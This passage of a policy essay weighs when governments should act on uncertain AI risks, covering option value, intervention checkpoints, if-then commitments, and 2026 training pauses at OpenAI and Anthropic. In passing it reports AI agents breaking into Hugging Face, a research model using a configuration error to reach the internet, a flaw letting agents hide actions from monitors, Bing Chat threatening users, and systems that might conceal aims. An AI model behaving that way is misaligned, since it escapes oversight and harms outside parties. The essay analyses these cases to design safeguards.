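A precaution is much easier to justify if the government can undo it. Suppose the restriction costs 10 in each of two periods, and that by the end of the first everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous. The government can restrict the technology now and lift the restriction if the technology proves safe. The expected cost is 10 plus a 5% chance of another 10, or 10.5, so waiting is better only if $w$ is above about 80%.

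### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that option value can be a reason to delay an irreversible development, even for someone who cares only about average results.

Suppose a council can sell a wood to a builder for £1 million. If a rare orchid grows there, the wood is worth £1.8 million to the town, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The chances are even, and a botanist will find out next spring. Keeping the wood is worth £900,000 on average, which is less than the builder would pay. But if the council waits, it can keep the wood if she finds the orchid and sell it if she doesn't, which is worth £1.4 million on average, or £400,000 more than selling now.

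With AI, it is less obvious which choice can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download. If the developer delays the release by three months, it can still choose whether to release the model. But a precaution can be hard to reverse too. Companies that profit from having a licence may lobby to keep a licensing system long after the reason for it has gone.

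Gollier and Treich (2003) applied this reasoning to the precautionary principle in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*. The prospect of better evidence can justify more caution now, since caution may keep options open. It can also justify less caution, since people can choose a better-targeted and cheaper measure once they know more. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which isn't always the more cautious one.

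### Whether delay or use teaches more

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be harmful. People learn about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may not be able to switch back. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first, then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because more is at stake while people are still learning.

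In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that whether to adopt AI slowly depends on how people learn about its harms. If they discover harms only by using AI, slower adoption delays discovery. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A trial of 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while a trial of 50,000 would almost certainly reveal it. Gans's argument is stronger when people can easily stop using the technology.

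For the chatbot, Gans seems right, provided that somebody is collecting the complaints. His argument works less well for loss of control. A system that hid an unintended aim until nobody could correct it would build up a good record in the meantime, so wider use would reassure people when they should be more worried. The first serious harm might also be too large to learn from.

Slower public adoption wouldn't remove the danger either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not serving customers. People can learn from such tests without waiting for millions of users, but the developer has to contain the system and share the results.

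### Whether there will be later chances to intervene

Some sceptics think there is no hurry because no AI system could go from answering questions to destroying humanity in a single step. A system would first need new abilities, access to important systems, and money or equipment, and people could intervene at each stage. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument from "checkpoints for intervention" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

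The argument is reasonable if the checkpoints work independently. If five checkpoints each have an independent 60% chance of stopping a dangerous system, only about 1% of dangerous systems would get through. But one cause could defeat all five, since the system might be good at hiding what it is doing, or competing companies might refuse to stop. If there is a 20% chance of such a cause, the share that gets through rises to about 21%.

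If general capabilities improve without sudden jumps, as DeepMind assumes, checkpoints are more likely. But people may not recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, or may not agree to act. OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only after they had done damage, and those agents weren't trying to take over.

OpenAI itself now describes a "closing window" for establishing safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. Companies have their own reasons for asking for particular laws at particular times, so its statement isn't strong evidence. The checkpoints argument is still useful, because the chance that a checkpoint works is much the same as $w$ in the calculation. Anyone who relies on later checkpoints should be willing to fund the inspectors and set up the emergency powers and shutdown procedures that would make them work.

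### Four policies for the meantime

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow scientific understanding. If a policy is "highly committal", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". This standard protects people from expensive laws against dangers that don't exist. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, or how much AI adds to what people could already do with other tools. If a search engine already explains how to pick a lock, a chatbot that also explains it adds little.

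Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring too much evidence before acting can stop people from ever getting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI (like banning a food ingredient), from process regulation, which limits how they do it (like requiring a nutrition label). Limited scientific knowledge can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

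In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures governments could use to seek evidence about AI risks. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain one. The measures include requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents.

Without such rules, companies have good reasons not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could be used against the company in court. They also give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

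Casper and colleagues consider the objection that information-gathering leads to tighter regulation. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that persuading people is the purpose of evidence. Their answer is mostly convincing, though they are too quick to call the burden of extra paperwork negligible. Reports take skilled people's time, and they do no good if the regulator has nobody to read them. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the ties don't make the paper's argument wrong.

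The two camps are closer than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues apply the high standard only to highly committal policies, and they too call for a registry and incident reporting. The camps would disagree more about a ban or a licence than about requiring a company to report that its agents had broken into someone else's computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong and to recover from it. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better off whether a hostile government, a criminal or an escaped AI agent shuts down its computers, and nobody has to predict which. Resilience is the best policy for people who distrust all the forecasts. It can't help anyone recover from extinction, but it can help prevent extinction if it stops a smaller disaster from growing.

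An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or sign of danger appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that finds its model can do this must make sure that users can't easily get such help, and delay the release if necessary. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be that capable can still agree on what to do if it is.

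These policies improve different parts of the two-period calculation. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a timely warning if nobody prepares, and that acting now still costs 20. With invented figures for the effects:

| Policy | Assumed effect | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for strong evidence | None | 25.5 |
| Evidence-seeking rules | Spend 1 to make warnings more likely, raising the 50% to 70% | 16.7 |
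| If-then commitment | Spend 1 to have the response ready, raising the 50% to 70% | 16.7 |
| Resilience | Spend 2 to cut the loss from 1,000 to 600 | 17.5 |
| Last three together | Spend 4 to raise the 50% to 80% and cut the loss to 600 | 10.8 |

The order of the middle three depends entirely on the invented figures. But if the government gets a timely warning only half the time, waiting without preparing is worse than acting at once, and waiting with cheap preparations can be better than either. The if-then row also assumes that whoever made the promise keeps it.

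### What happened to the companies' commitments in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The main weakness of a promise that one company makes alone is that keeping it hurts the company most when rivals are close behind, and the company can rewrite it before it has to keep it.

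OpenAI's commitments worked better in August. The company requires safeguards at two capability levels. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

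OpenAI had set that condition in advance, and it paused when the model might have met the condition, without waiting for proof. But the pause also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much the commitment achieved on its own. A good trigger would have led to stronger containment before the agents got out.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

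In a separate review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

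Also in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Because giving up a finished product is expensive, this is better evidence than written policies that a company will act on a bad test result.

Anthropic then slowed down, though no pledge required it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay.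 Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened. Nobody else saw the original date, and the company decides when its safeguards are ready. It had also just gone public, so looking responsible could be worth money. That criticism is a fair reason to demand verification, but it isn't evidence that the pause didn't happen. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could check such dates if the company let them publish what they found.

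Limits on what outside evaluators may publish are a problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, saying it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI). The public can hardly tell whether Anthropic is following its policy if a METR employee can say only that a threshold looks crossed.

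These cases involve two companies over less than a year. They show that developers will sometimes accept delays and lost revenue, but the pauses were short, and the companies chose when to start and stop them. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and later slowed down anyway, which suggests that a written pledge is neither necessary nor enough to make a developer slow down.

Both companies now want common rules. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that its September pause was costly and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation, though he thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither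 feasible nor desirable. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposal would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Common rules would make it easier to keep a promise, but the leading companies may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

### Setting triggers, review dates and expiry clauses

A trigger needs a measure that people can agree on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be.

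As Exame points out, laboratories use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity at the earlier stage. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. It would therefore be a reasonable trigger for more testing, but not for a ban. A ban should depend on evidence more closely tied to harm, such as whether a model can break out of a secured computer or help a novice make a weapon.

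The trigger should come early enough for people to respond. If safeguards take $t$ months to prepare and the chosen measure doubles every $d$ months,

$$\text{trigger level}=\frac{\text{level thought dangerous}}{2^{t/d}}$$

If a response takes eight months to prepare and a capability doubles every four months, the trigger for starting should be a quarter of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every two months, the trigger should be a sixteenth. When nobody knows the dangerous level, officials can at least ask how long the response would take and whether they are likely to have that long.

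The rule should also specify in advance how to handle an uncertain measurement. Suppose a company must take extra precautions once its research is going twice as fast as before. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was going about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company could argue either that it had reached the threshold or that it hadn't. The rule could use the top of the range when a late response might be disastrous, and the middle when extra caution would be very expensive.

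Under OpenAI's internal monitoring rules, staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. They don't have to wait for proof of danger, which could take too long, and the pause ends if the alert turns out to be false. The expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Help Net Security. The same approach could work for whole training runs, with a longer deadline and someone outside the company checking the staff's conclusion.

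A waiting period doesn't require measuring how dangerous a model is. Amodei recommends that the law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait. Suppose each generation takes 120 days to build and is needed to build the next. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations a year from 3.0 to 2.7, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to 1.7. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, there would be 18 generations a year without a wait, 11 with a 14-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. The rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest, though by less than these figures suggest if researchers kept working with older models.

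The extra time helps only if people use it well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. Fixing 18,000 security flaws is worthwhile either way. But if nobody knows how to stop a very capable system from hiding its aims, six weeks probably won't be enough to find out. A pause should therefore end when developers meet stated conditions, such as passing an outside test, and not just because a set date has arrived.

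Review dates keep a rule from going out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the goal's original wording, its deadline and the date in October when the company says it met the goal. Publishing old versions lets readers see whether a company has quietly made a goal easier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also promised a policy on the speed of development by that date, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether it kept the promise.

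A yearly review may be too slow. A measure that doubles every seven months grows about threefold between reviews, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Lawmakers could require an extra review whenever the measure doubles, a serious incident occurs, or a well-run study contradicts an assumption behind the rule. Reviews should be able to loosen rules as well as tighten them, because people will be more willing to accept an early precaution if they believe it can end.

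An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits an expensive restriction based on weak evidence, such as a temporary limit on training very large models, because its supporters would have to show after 18 months or so that it was still worth the cost. It suits incident reporting less well. A year with few incidents might mean that the danger was imaginary, but people need the reports to know how many incidents there were.

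Expiry is also a bad default for a ban on something irreversible. If legislators missed a deadline and a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights lapsed for a day, a developer could publish the weights that day, and renewing the ban wouldn't get them back.
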